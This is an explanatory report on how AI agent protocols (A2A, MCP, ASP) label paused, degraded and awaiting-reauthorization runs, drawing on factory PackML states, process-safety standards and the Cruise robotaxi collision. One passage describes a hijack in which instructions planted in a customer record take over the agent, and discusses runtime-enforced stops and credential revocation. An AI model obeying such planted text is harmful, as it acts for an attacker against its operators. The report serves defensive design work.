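# Paused, degraded and awaiting-reauthorization states for AI agents

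## Runs, states and the words agent protocols use for them

An AI agent is software in which a language model decides each step toward a goal that a person has set, and acts through other programs. Agents now work for hours at a time, and during a run an agent is often stopped or limited without being broken, because someone has halted it, a service it depends on has gone down, or its permission has expired. Paused, degraded and awaiting-reauthorization states consist of labels that show these conditions and rules on who may end them. Operators of industrial machinery have long had similar labels. Most of the labels in agent protocols were added in 2025 and 2026, and they differ from one protocol to another.

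### What happens in a run

A run is one piece of delegated work by an agent, from its start to its final result. In each loop of a run, the model receives the goal and a record of everything so far, then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a database, a payment service or a mail server. The runtime, the software around the model, passes the request to the tool, adds the reply to the record and calls the model again. Because the model only produces text and can act on the world only through the runtime, the runtime must enforce any pause or permission check.

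Some tool calls only read data, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent such as a payment, a deleted row or a sent message. In ordinary software, a programmer specifies in advance which side effects can occur and in what order. An agent builds and revises its plan while it works, as Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, which proposes an architecture for running agents. They note that a request to investigate a failed software deployment may lead to file reads, new processes, network connections, credential use and configuration changes. The operator, the person or team responsible for the deployed agents, therefore cannot look up beforehand what a run will do and depends on what the system reports along the way.

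### A billing migration at three in the morning

Suppose a company is replacing its billing system and has 10,000 customer accounts to move. At 10 p.m. an operator starts an agent to move them. For each account, the agent reads the old record, creates the account in the new system, closes it in the old one and e-mails the customer about the move. To finish by 6 a.m., it must average one account every 2.9 seconds. The last three steps have side effects, and the e-mail is irreversible.

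At three the operator on call opens a dashboard that has two labels, "running" and "failed". The dashboard shows "running". Any of these may be true:

- The mail service went down at midnight. Accounts keep moving and no customer hears about it.
- The new billing system answers slowly, and at the present rate the run will end some time in the afternoon.
- The agent has come to an account with a disputed balance, has proposed writing off the sum, and the proposal is sitting unanswered.
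- The credential for the new system expired at twenty to two, and the system has refused every call since.
- A colleague halted the run at two to look into a complaint and then went off shift.
- Nothing is wrong.

Each of these calls for a different response, and the last calls for none. "Failed" is hardly clearer. It may mean that the runtime crashed after closing the old record of account 6,214 but before sending the e-mail, so someone has to inspect that account by hand. It may also mean that the credential has expired but every finished account is in order, so the run can continue once it has a new credential. An operator who takes "failed" to mean "start again" may send thousands of customers a second e-mail, and possibly a second bill.

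### States, transitions and the conditions on them

Engineers describe this sort of behaviour with a state machine, which consists of a set of states, exactly one of which holds at a time, and a set of permitted transitions between them. A transition usually has a condition. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a design for deciding which agents a company may publish in its internal catalogue, gives a formal version. Let *S* be the set of states and *E* the available evidence. A transition function δ: *S* × *E* → *S* takes the present state *s* and some evidence *e* to a new state *s′*, and δ(*s*, *e*) = *s′* is defined only where gate(*s′*, *e*) is true, meaning that the evidence meets the condition for entering *s′*.

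For the disputed balance, *s* is "awaiting approval", *s′* is "working", and *e* is the record of an answer. The gate is true only if the answer approves this specific write-off and comes from someone entitled to approve it. While the proposal is unanswered, the run stays in "awaiting approval".

This report gives separate names to the conditions that the operator could not tell apart. A run is *paused* when an outside order or rule has halted it and the runtime has kept its work so that it can resume. It is *degraded* when it still works but something it uses, such as the mail service, is missing or worse than normal. It is *restricted* when it still works but someone has deliberately narrowed its permissions. A run *awaiting approval* has halted until someone entitled to decide approves or rejects one proposed action. A run *awaiting reauthorization* has halted because its authority to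 act has lapsed or been withdrawn, and someone must grant it again.

All five states are non-terminal, meaning the run can still leave them and continue. A run never leaves a terminal state, such as completed, failed or cancelled, so the runtime can then discard its saved progress and give up its credentials. If a run is only waiting, the runtime needs to keep its progress.

Ending a run also requires cleanup. An earlier paper by Sharma and Shah, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), notes that an agent may have outstanding tool calls, or access tokens it has passed to others, when someone terminates it. The paper proposes fixed rules under which the system cancels the open calls, revokes the tokens, closes the sessions and writes a final audit record. If the system cannot cancel a call, it should record a compensating action or a limited repair plan. For example, if the migration stops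 for good while fifty e-mails wait in the mail server's queue, the agent is terminated but the e-mails may still go out.

### What A2A, MCP and ASP can express

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's central assumption that the agent at the other end is opaque. The delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. It receives a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, so it can easily miss a condition that isn't on the state list.

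The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. Its Tasks extension is for slow tool calls. The tool's server returns an identifier instead of keeping the connection open, and the agent's side uses it to check the status from time to time. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) traces the extension from an experimental feature in November 2025 to an official extension in July 2026. A2A and MCP both use the word "task", but for units of work of different sizes. If a planning agent in the finance department had delegated the billing migration, the whole night's work would be one A2A task, and a forty-minute export of old records within it would be one MCP task.

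Agents use the Agent Status Protocol (ASP) to report their condition to a status server, where dashboards and other programs can read it. ASP does not delegate work or call tools. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* on 16 October as a proposal for discussion, and no standards body has endorsed it. A2A and MCP are in use, but it is not yet clear whether anyone beyond its designers will adopt ASP.

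The A2A values below follow Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Version 1.0 messages use the form TASK_STATE_WORKING where older versions used "working", the spelling ASP borrowed. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both A2A and MCP, lists this change from the older form in its migration notes.

| Condition | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks | ASP 0.1 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received, not started | submitted | none | task: submitted |
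| Waiting behind other work | none | none | task: queued |
| In progress | working | working | task: working |
| Part of the work passed to another agent | none | none | task: delegated |
| Repeating a failed step | none | none | task: retrying |
| Needs input | input required | input_required | task: input-required |
| Needs authorization | auth required | none | task: auth-required |
| **Awaiting approval** | no value of its own | no value of its own; uses input_required | task: awaiting-approval |
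| **Paused** | none | none | lifecycle: paused |
| **Degraded** | none | none | health: degraded |
| Finished | completed (terminal) | completed (terminal) | task: completed (terminal) |
| Ended with an error | failed (terminal) | failed (terminal) | task: failed (terminal) |
| Cancelled | canceled (terminal) | cancelled (terminal) | task: canceled (terminal) |
| Declined by the agent | rejected (terminal) | none | task: rejected (terminal) |
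| Ran past its time limit | none | none | task: timed-out (terminal) |
| Unknown | unspecified | none | task: unknown |
| Other lifecycle values | none | none | registering, initializing, online, idle, busy, at-capacity, draining, stopping, offline, unreachable, crashed |
| Other health values | none | none | healthy, rate-limited, quota-exhausted, dependency-down, auth-error, overloaded, unhealthy, stalled |
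| Place in a conversation ("floor") | none | none | not-joined, invited, joined, requesting-floor, has-floor, yielded, floor-revoked, left |
| Governance | none | none | normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy-violation, under-review |

Only ASP can express paused and degraded, and only ASP has a separate value for awaiting approval. The overview page of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* puts approval gates under input_required, and the nearest state in A2A is also "input required". In both protocols, a request to approve writing off a customer's debt has the same status as a question about date formats, and only the accompanying message distinguishes them.

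Short lists of states are defensible because a client that has delegated work mainly needs to know whether it must do something, and "input required" and "auth required" cover that. A2A calls these two *interrupted* states, and a client waiting for a reply to its message gets control back when the task reaches one of them. When the remote operator has paused the task and will resume it, the client doesn't have to do anything, but it still has a deadline. If "working" can also mean that someone halted the job an hour ago, the finance department cannot tell whether to wait, call somebody or cancel.

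### One list or several

A2A and MCP give each task one value from one list. Gosmar and colleagues instead report state along five dimensions that vary independently. *Lifecycle* covers the agent as a running program. *Health* covers how well it can work, and *task* covers the progress of each piece of work. *Floor* records its place in a conversation among several agents, where one holds the floor and others queue for it. *Governance* covers restrictions that the agent itself, a safety component or an operator has placed on it, and its value "sandboxed" corresponds to "restricted". Lifecycle, health and governance have one value per agent, task has one per piece of work, and floor has one per conversation.

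At three in the morning, the migration agent's lifecycle state can therefore be "busy" while its health is "degraded" because it has switched to a slower backup mail service. The task that holds the disputed account can be "awaiting-approval" while a second task keeps moving the other accounts. The operator can see that the mail service and the disputed account both need attention, and that neither is a reason to stop the run.

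Splitting the state into separate lists keeps the number of names small. ASP has 12 values for lifecycle, 9 for health, 14 for task, 8 for floor and 5 for governance, or 48 in all. Taking one value from each list gives 12 × 9 × 14 × 8 × 5 = 60,480 combinations. Most make no sense, such as an agent that is offline and has the floor, but a single list would need a separate name for every combination that does occur, or would have to leave some out.

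A single list of run states leaves some conditions out. Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System paper lists thirteen states: received, normalized, authorized, discovering, planned, executing, verifying, retrying, fallback, escalated, completed, terminated and failed. Work pauses only in "escalated", which means that the run is waiting for a decision by an accountable human or an independent authority. If the mail service is down while the write-off awaits an answer, the run is "escalated" and no state records the mail fault. "Fallback" has a similar gap. It applies while the system selects and binds an alternative provider, but the run then returns to "executing", which doesn't show that it is using the alternative. The runtime emits a provider.degraded event when the trouble starts, but an operator who opens the dashboard an hour later would have to find that event in the log.

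Sharma and Shah specify which states may follow each of the thirteen. "Escalated", for example, may lead only back to authorized, planned or executing, or on to terminated or failed. They also distinguish "terminated", a deliberate stop by policy or authority, from "failed", where execution could not complete within the permitted recovery attempts. Rules in this form suit mechanical checking, which the paper proposes for properties such as no execution without authorization.

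ASP is looser here. It restricts lifecycle and floor transitions and prevents a task from leaving a terminal state. But any health value may follow any other, and a change in one dimension usually implies nothing about the others. An agent may therefore report lifecycle "paused" and task "working" at the same time, and an operator cannot tell from this whether a tool call is still running or the task label is out of date.

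Because "paused" is a lifecycle value, it applies to the whole agent. If the migration agent also handles refund requests, an operator who wants to halt only the migration has no standard ASP value for this, although the draft allows custom values with the prefix "x-".

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, already splits state in this way. It gives each unit of work, called a pod, a single "phase" such as Running. *Pod Conditions* explains that the phase alone is not enough, because a pod may be Running but not ready to serve requests. Kubernetes therefore adds a set of conditions, each marked true, false or unknown, with a reason and the time of the last change. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* uses a strict single list of states but also keeps a separate flag. When a published agent has gone too long without re-evaluation, the registry flags it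 as stale without changing its state, and only a failed re-evaluation moves it to "deprecated". Both designs combine an ordered list of stages with separate facts that can be true at any stage, which looks like a better starting point for agents than using either alone.

Gosmar and colleagues argue that a plain health check is not enough, which is why the five dimensions are needed. A health check shows whether a process is alive and ready. The migration agent is both while its proposal waits for an answer, while a provider is rate-limiting its calls, and after a safety component has quarantined it.

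### When the label hides the condition

A state list can also lose information that the underlying system has. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Tasks* specification reserves "failed" for errors at the level of JSON-RPC, the message format MCP requests use. When a tool runs, hits a problem and returns a result marked `isError: true`, the task must end as "completed". The specification's example is a completed task whose result reads "Failed to process request: invalid input".

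The rule separates faults in the exchange of messages from faults in the work because software handles the two differently. The error is still recorded in the result, one level below the status, but a dashboard that counts only statuses will miss it. Suppose the migration agent submits accounts in batches of 500 and the new billing system rejects one batch as malformed. The status is "completed", although 500 customers have no account in the new system. The specification's example of a "failed" task is a call that exceeded a rate limit, which may well succeed a few minutes later. The dashboard would count that call as a failure and the rejected batch, which needs a person to fix it, as finished work.

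Corti, which sells AI agents for healthcare, offers A2A over both JSON-RPC and REST. JSON-RPC clients receive all the task states, but REST clients receive "failed" with a descriptive message when the state is "auth required" or "rejected". Ghumare notes that A2A requires its different kinds of connection to be functionally equivalent. Corti's are not equivalent in how they report these two states.

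Reporting "rejected" as "failed" does limited damage, since both states are terminal. But Corti rejects a task only before processing starts, so a rejected task has no side effects and is safe to submit again, which is not true of a task that failed halfway. Reporting "auth required" as "failed" is worse because it presents a non-terminal state as terminal. According to Corti's documentation, a task in that state returns to "working" once someone supplies the missing authentication. A client on the REST interface receives "failed", however, and under A2A's rules a failed task cannot resume, so the natural response is to start a new run. In the billing migration, that run would begin at account 1 while the old one was still waiting for a credential partway through the list. The descriptive message gives the real reason, but in free text that a person can read and an automatic retry rule is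 likely to ignore.

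## How factory machines tell one kind of stop from another

Packaging lines present the same problem as the billing dashboard. A filler, a capper and a labeller, often from different makers, pass bottles down the line. If the labeller stops, its label roll may be empty, its drive may have failed, or no bottles may be arriving. An empty roll needs an operator, a failed drive needs a mechanic, and a shortage of bottles needs nobody at the labeller. PackML (Packaging Machine Language) gives such conditions separate names and specifies how a machine may leave each one.

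### From batch control to PackML

PackML is an offshoot of ISA-88, a standard for plants that make products such as medicines in batches. According to Control Engineering's *ISA88 Part 5 workgroup reviews PackML status, ISA88 TR02 document* (2011), the International Society of Automation (ISA) began work on ISA-88 in the late 1980s. The Organization for Machine Automation and Control, an industry group, started a counterpart for packaging machines in the early 2000s. An ISA technical report, ISA-TR88.00.02, aligned the two in 2008, and "PackML" now usually means this report.

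The second edition of ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015) is guidance rather than a binding standard, and plants adapt it freely. In Food Engineering's *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?*, David Cohen of the machine builder Allpax complains that every plant has its own tweaks.

In 2005, PackML replaced its ten-state model with the 17 states it still has, according to *TR88.00.02 Implementation Pack ML*, a Beckhoff USA Community guide for machine programmers. The current edition, ISA (2022), mostly changed other parts of PackML. Food Engineering lists a revised state diagram, new example modes and extra data fields for reporting a machine's configuration to a supervising system. The edition also dropped the "Remote" interface, a set of fields that neighbouring machines could use to send each other commands. Beckhoff's guide also lists one change to the state logic, a command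 called Complete that ends production.

### Seventeen states, six of them for waiting

The table groups PackML's states by purpose, with the wait states in bold.

| Purpose | States |
|---|---|
| Normal production | Resetting, **Idle**, Starting, Execute, Completing, **Complete** |
| Halt for a cause inside the machine | Holding, **Held**, Unholding |
| Halt for a cause elsewhere on the line | Suspending, **Suspended**, Unsuspending |
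| Ordered stop | Stopping, **Stopped** |
| Fault or emergency | Aborting, **Aborted**, Clearing |

In normal production, a machine waits in Idle until it receives a Start command. It prepares in Starting and makes its product in Execute. Once it has made the required number, it shuts the process down in Completing and waits in Complete. A Reset command takes it through Resetting and back to Idle.

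The ISA text quoted in Chen's *PackML从会到不会* (2026), a set of study notes on the standard, defines the two types of state. In an acting state, the machine carries out a procedure for a finite time or until it reaches a specific condition. In a wait state, it has achieved a defined set of conditions and maintains them. Food Engineering lists the Execute state as acting, while Chen counts it as both.

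Schneider Electric's *ET_Cmd* notes that a machine can leave a wait state only on a command. The command can come from a person, a supervising system, or the machine's own program when a sensor reading changes.

Acting states exist because a machine cannot stop well instantly. When a capper receives a Stop command, a bottle may be under the capping head, with several more behind it. Kyle VanDruten, an engineer quoted by Food Engineering, says products need to clear the machine before its components stop. The right procedure also depends on the kind of stop. In the Stopping state, the machine runs the logic for a controlled stop, while in the Aborting state it comes to a rapid safe stop, which may mean losing the bottles inside.

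E Tech Group's *Part 3 of 3 Understanding S88 States* explains that each acting state in ISA-88 can have its own program routine. A Hold command interrupts the Running routine and starts the Holding routine. The machine reports "Holding" to signal to the supervising system that it is processing the request, and reports "Held" only when the routine has finished. A later Restart command starts the Restarting routine, and the machine returns to Running when that routine finishes.

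With both labels, an operator can tell whether the machine has only received an order or has also carried it out. The billing migration needs the same distinction. When the colleague halted it at two, the agent may have just closed an old account but not yet sent the e-mail. Finishing that account would take seconds, but if the agent was waiting for the forty-minute export, the halt might not take full effect until twenty to three. ASP is the only agent protocol with values for the interval between receiving a halt and completing it, "draining" and "stopping".

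### Held, Suspended, Stopped and Aborted

The OPC Foundation, which publishes a common standard for communication between industrial devices, has translated the 2015 model into its own format. Its definitions distinguish the four stops by what causes them and what ends them.

A machine goes to *Held* when something inside it requires a pause. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* gives the examples of low materials and minor issues that need an operator. The machine or an operator may order the hold, which ends when the internal condition clears or an operator issues Unhold. A labeller that runs out of labels, for example, can go straight back to work once someone fits a new roll, without passing through Resetting. A held machine may still "dry-cycle", or run through its motions without making product.

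A machine is *Suspended* when the cause of its stop is outside it. Either the next machine cannot take more product ("blocked") or the previous one is not delivering enough ("starved"). The machine typically resumes without an operator when space or supply returns. In Automation World, Ron MacDonald of Nestlé describes a capper that jams. Bottles pile up behind it until they trip the blocked sensor, and the line goes into Suspended. By the OPC Foundation's definitions, the filler that feeds the capper is Suspended, because only the capper has an internal problem. An operator who can see both machines' labels therefore knows to go to the capper.

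MacDonald adds that after the repair the capper has to work faster than normal to clear the backlog, so a buyer should check that it can sustain the higher speed. Similarly, an agent that has hit a rate limit (a cap on how many calls a service accepts in a given time) may hit it again if it tries to catch up too fast.

A machine enters the *Stopped* state after a Stop command. According to the OPC Foundation's *6.3.7 PackMLMachineStateMachineType*, it has come to a controlled stop with its power on and its communications working. It leaves this state on a Reset command and then needs a Start command before it produces anything.

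A machine enters *Aborted* after an Abort command or a machine fault, either of which can occur at any time. In an emergency stop, the safety system trips the machine directly and also signals the state model to abort, so the protection does not depend on the state model. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType* specifies that the machine leaves Aborted only on an explicit Clear command, after someone has corrected the fault. Engineers call this kind of state *latched*, meaning that it lasts until an authorized person clears it, even if the cause has already gone.

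A PackML machine also usually starts up in Aborted, or alternatively in Stopped, according to the OPC Foundation's *6.3.5 StateMachines Overview*, so turning it off and on does not bypass the Clear command. An agent runtime that set every run back to "working" when it restarted after a crash would lose this protection.

The names for these stops vary more between standards than the distinctions do. In the OPC Foundation's *6.2.5 ISA95InterruptedStateMachineType*, which describes factory job orders instead of machines, "Held" means that some constraint has stopped the job and "Suspended" means that the execution system stopped it deliberately. In PackML, an operator's deliberate halt would be a hold. The OPC Foundation's *Held* (2020) also covers waiting for a downstream problem, which the newer definitions assign to Suspended. An agent system that borrows these words should therefore record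 the cause in a separate field.

A PackML machine can be in only one state at a time, which is also a problem when two things go wrong at once. Suppose a labeller is Suspended for lack of bottles when its label roll runs out. The 2015 edition has no transition from Suspended to Holding, so the labeller's state cannot show the empty roll until bottles arrive. The OPC Foundation added that transition as an optional extension, but the state can still show only one of the two problems.

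### From Aborted back to Execute

Suppose the capper's drive fails during production. The fault takes the capper from Execute through Aborting to Aborted, and a mechanic replaces the drive. The way back then takes three commands:

1. **Clear** takes the capper into Clearing, where its program tries to clear the recorded faults. If it succeeds, the capper goes to Stopped. If a fault persists, the capper falls back to Aborting, as Chen notes.
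2. **Reset** takes it into Resetting, where it tries to remove any remaining errors or causes of the stop. No hazardous motion should happen at this stage. If all is well, the capper goes to Idle.
3. **Start** takes it through Starting, where it completes its preparations, and into Execute.

A Held machine needs at most one command, Unhold, because it has only been waiting for something like a new label roll. After an abort, the machine's condition is uncertain, and the Clear, Reset and Start commands each follow a further check. Only Start resumes production. In general engineering usage, a *reset* clears a latched state and a *restart* starts the work again. PackML splits the reset between Clear and Reset, and Start is the restart. Chen mentions that builders commonly use one physical control for both Clear and Reset, but Start remains a separate action.

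### Which states a simple machine can leave out

Seventeen states are too many for a simple machine. Since the 2015 edition, PackML has had a minimum set of four: Stopped, Idle, Execute and Aborted. Beckhoff USA Community narrows the seventeen to these four by asking what the machine has to do. The same questions apply fairly well to agents, and the right-hand column gives the answers for the billing migration.

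| Question | States to leave out if the answer is no | Billing migration |
|---|---|---|
| Must items in progress run out before the job ends? | Completing, Complete | Yes. The last e-mails must leave the queue. |
| Can the machine detect that it is starved or blocked, and does it need to leave Execute when it is? | Suspending, Suspended, Unsuspending | Yes, if the wait is long. The 6 a.m. deadline is at risk. |
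| Must an operator do anything to keep it in Execute? | Holding, Held, Unholding | Yes. Someone has to decide on disputed balances. |
| Must anything wind down in an emergency, or can everything go off at once? | Aborting | Yes. The runtime must cancel open calls and revoke access tokens. |
| Does a normal stop need a sequence that takes time? | Stopping | Yes. The agent should finish the current account. |
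| Must parts start up in a certain order? | Resetting | Yes. The credential must work before the agent checks the last account. |
| Does clearing a fault need a sequence? | Clearing | Yes. Someone must find out which side effects took place. |

Beckhoff's guide applies the minimum set of states to a camera system that inspects parts on a belt. The system can safely stay in Execute when no parts arrive. Similarly, an agent that answers staff questions from a product manual would probably need only four states, because it only reads and can stop anywhere and start again. The migration needs all 17 states, or nearly all, mainly because it has side effects.

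The guide advises against using fewer than four states. Stopped and Aborted must stay separate because the line controller, which coordinates the machines, reacts differently to them. After an abort, it may need to abort the neighbouring machines too, but after an ordinary stop it may only stop or suspend them. The distinction would also matter to other agents using the migration's output. They could wait through an ordinary stop, but if someone had tampered with the migration agent, they should stop using what it had already sent them.

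Leaving out Complete causes a less obvious problem. If a machine has only Aborted, Idle and Execute, a controller that sends Start and reads "Idle" a moment later can't tell whether the machine hasn't started or has already finished. The Complete command in the 2022 edition solves this by keeping the machine in Execute until the controller has seen that state and sent the command. An agent that returns to "idle" after each run creates the same ambiguity, and a client that guesses wrong may order the migration twice.

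A machine can also have different states in different modes. The OPC Foundation notes that maintenance mode has no Suspended or Complete state. If a trial run of the migration changes nothing outside the agent, it could likewise use fewer states than the real run. A team can add these states without rebuilding its runtime. Engineers often fit an older machine with a translation layer that converts its signals into PackML's, and software could do the same for an existing agent.

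### The billing agent in PackML's terms

A stop caused by a rate limit resembles the Suspended state. If the new billing system refuses further calls for ten minutes, the cause is outside the agent, and the runtime can resume when the time is up. Nobody needs to alert the operator unless the delay could cause a missed deadline.

Stopping to ask the operator a question resembles Held, though less closely. The disputed balance is in a customer's record, not inside the agent, so it is hard to call the cause internal. But as with the empty label roll, a person has to supply something before work can continue from the same point.

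A suspected hijack resembles Aborted. In a hijack, the model follows instructions that an attacker planted in text the agent reads, such as a note in an old customer record. The runtime should halt the run at once and keep it halted, even if the agent's next output looks normal. The agent's assurance that all is well cannot clear the fault, because the planted text may have produced it. Clear would come after someone investigates, removes the text and traces the calls the agent made after reading it. Reset would issue a new credential and return the agent to a point saved before it read the note. Start would be a separate decision to let the run continue.

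PackML's Stopped state has no close equivalent for an agent run, because PackML describes a machine, which can take on another job, while a run is itself the job. An older scheme for factory jobs from NIST, the US standards institute, is more useful here. In that scheme, a held job has paused at a checkpoint and temporarily freed its resources, which corresponds to pausing an agent run. The supervising program treats a stopped job as finished, which corresponds to cancelling the run.

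The analogy between factory machines and AI agents is weakest after an abort. A machine's controller can use sensors to measure the position of the moving parts, and an operator can open the guard and look. If a cap is only half on, the operator throws the bottle away, and PackML has a counter for defective products.

An agent's runtime may have nothing to measure. Suppose it aborts the migration just after sending the request to create account 6,214 and before the reply arrives. The new system may have created the account or may never have received the request, and the runtime's record is the same in both cases. A query to the new system would probably show whether the account exists, but if the abort has revoked the agent's credential, a person or another program has to run the query. It may be impossible to establish whether the customer received the e-mail. Nobody can discard a partly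 migrated customer the way a factory discards a badly capped bottle.

An aborted agent therefore needs a list of the actions whose outcome is unknown, which PackML does not provide. Whoever clears the abort has to check each action on that list. If it is still unknown whether an e-mail was sent, for example, the person who restarts the run must choose between possibly sending it twice and possibly not sending it at all.

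## What counts as a safe state

An operator who halts the billing migration may leave one customer half moved. Whether the run can stay like that until morning depends on what could happen to the customer in the meantime. Engineers of chemical plants, machines, cars and spacecraft face the same problem. They call a condition that can last without causing harm a *safe state*, and reaching one often takes some work.

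### Safe states in a process plant

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. The final draft of its first edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 1997), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". EUC stands for "equipment under control", such as a machine or a plant, and safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the version for process industries such as chemicals, has the same definition with "process" in place of "EUC".

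The definition is general because the details depend on the plant. IEC 61511 requires designers to define a safe state for each safety function. For excess pressure in a reactor, the safe state might be "feed valve closed, vent open". Both standards note that a process may pass through several intermediate safe states, and that some last only under continuous control. For example, a reactor that produces its own heat may be safe after a shutdown only while cooling water flows.

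A state can also be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, gives a later ISO definition, which notes that a state safe for one function may make a different hazard more likely. IEC 61511 also calls for designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. Agents could have this problem too. If twenty runs stop safely by handing their unfinished cases to the same two clerks, an urgent case may wait for days.

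A *safety instrumented system* uses sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves to bring the plant to its safe state. When a sensor reading passes a set trip point, the logic solver must signal the valve to close within a specified response time. The system is normally separate from the plant's ordinary controls, so a fault in those controls doesn't disable the protection. Operators also normally have a manual stop that bypasses the logic solver. Unless the designers specify otherwise, the safe state is latched, meaning the plant stays in it until someone starts a reset.

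An agent needs a similar separation, which is another reason the runtime should enforce a stop rather than the model. A service that can refuse the agent's credential adds protection that works whatever the model does.

### When to remove power

Many safety valves are *de-energize-to-trip*. Electric power holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it when the power fails. A cut cable or a dead power supply therefore has the same effect as a deliberate trip. But a loose wire can also shut down a healthy plant, so IEC 61511 requires designers to set a maximum rate for such false trips.

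Some equipment, such as a pump that floods a burning room with water, needs power to reach its safe state. For this equipment, IEC 61511 requires a check that the circuit is intact, a backup supply such as a battery, and detection of power loss.

A credential that expires every ten minutes unless the runtime renews it is the software version of de-energize-to-trip. If the control server crashes, the agent soon loses its access. By contrast, a revocation message works only if it gets through. But expiry only prevents further actions. If the credential expires just after the agent creates a new billing account, the agent can no longer close the old one.

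Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping, which differ in when the drives lose power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them from the European edition of IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment. The right-hand column applies them to agents.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
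|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drives lose power at once, and the machine stops without control. | The runtime ends the run and the credentials stop working at once. |
| 1 | The drives keep power until the machine has stopped, then lose it. | The agent completes or undoes the current account, then loses its credentials. |
| 2 | The drives keep power during the stop and afterwards. | The agent completes the current account and waits with live credentials. |

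Category 1 exists because removing power immediately can make a machine take longer to stop. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, while a powered drive can brake it in seconds. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for a stop in the event of danger, but category 2 is not. A machine whose drives still have power could start moving again, and an agent that still has valid credentials could likewise act if the pause failed.

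Category 1 fits an ordinary pause of the billing migration well. In a suspected hijack, though, it leaves the last steps to the component under suspicion. It is then safer to use category 0 for the agent and have a person or a simple fixed program handle the unfinished account under a separate credential.

### The Cruise collision

A car that stops in traffic can be a hazard to others. When an automated car cannot complete a trip, it should reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible.

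On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The times below count from the moment the driverless car hit the pedestrian.

- **0 seconds:** The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly registers a side impact.
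- **0.23 seconds:** The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian.
- **1.78 seconds:** The car comes to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds:** The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving.
- **5.8 seconds:** A wheel slips against the pedestrian's legs. The software enters a degraded mode and slows the car.
- **8.8 seconds:** The car stops for good, after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

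If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise later changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same situation.

The car was already stationary at 1.78 seconds and waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified, and that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath. Moving with a person under the car can cause terrible injuries, whereas a few seconds' delay usually does little harm. Cruise did have a reason to clear the road quickly, because its stalled cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy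 criticism. Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. Stalled robotaxis also badly obstructed a city during a later blackout.

"Minimal risk condition" can mean either the state the software can reach or the state it ought to reach. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the two. The *attainable* condition takes the limits of the driving software as given, while the *expected* condition allows only for the limits of the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. The same gap can occur with agents. If a runtime kept no record of its calls, "stopped, with the outcome unknown" may be the best state it can reach, even though a runtime that kept one would have reached a better state.

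Regulators have left part of the definition of a safe state open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for a safe state. Under guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but it may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. The engineering association SAE pointed out in an April proposal, *ADS* (2026), that the draft regulation did not define an unsafe place to stop or require reports of stops in one.

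The Cruise collision shows that actions taken to clean up after a stop can do harm, and the same is true for agents. A runtime that automatically deletes a half-finished account may delete one that a customer has already paid into. If the runtime cannot determine what has happened, it should take no further action and request instructions.

### Spacecraft safe mode

After a fault, a spacecraft can enter *safe mode*, in which it shuts down its instruments and other nonessential equipment but maintains its power, orientation and communications. It then waits for engineers on the ground to find the cause and send commands. If it switched everything off, it might never recover, because its equipment could freeze and its antenna could drift away from Earth.

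NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to travel each way, so nobody on Earth could have guided the probe through the fault in real time. Engineers returned it to scientific work within days. They used a different rule for the flyby itself. If a fault occurred, the probe would try to correct it and carry on, because it would pass Pluto only once and could have missed the whole encounter while waiting for instructions.

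An agent in the equivalent state can still report but can't change anything. The runtime should still store the run's progress, answer status requests and accept orders from the operator. It can do this without the agent's credentials for the billing systems.

### What a stopped agent should leave behind

These cases suggest four conditions for calling a stopped run safe:

- No action is half done. If a task takes several calls, the run has either completed them, undone them or reached an intermediate point that can last.
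- The run holds no lock or open transaction. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. While it is open, the database may lock the records involved, so a run paused overnight could keep a clerk from correcting a customer's address.
- The agent's credentials are inactive, including any that it has passed to other agents.
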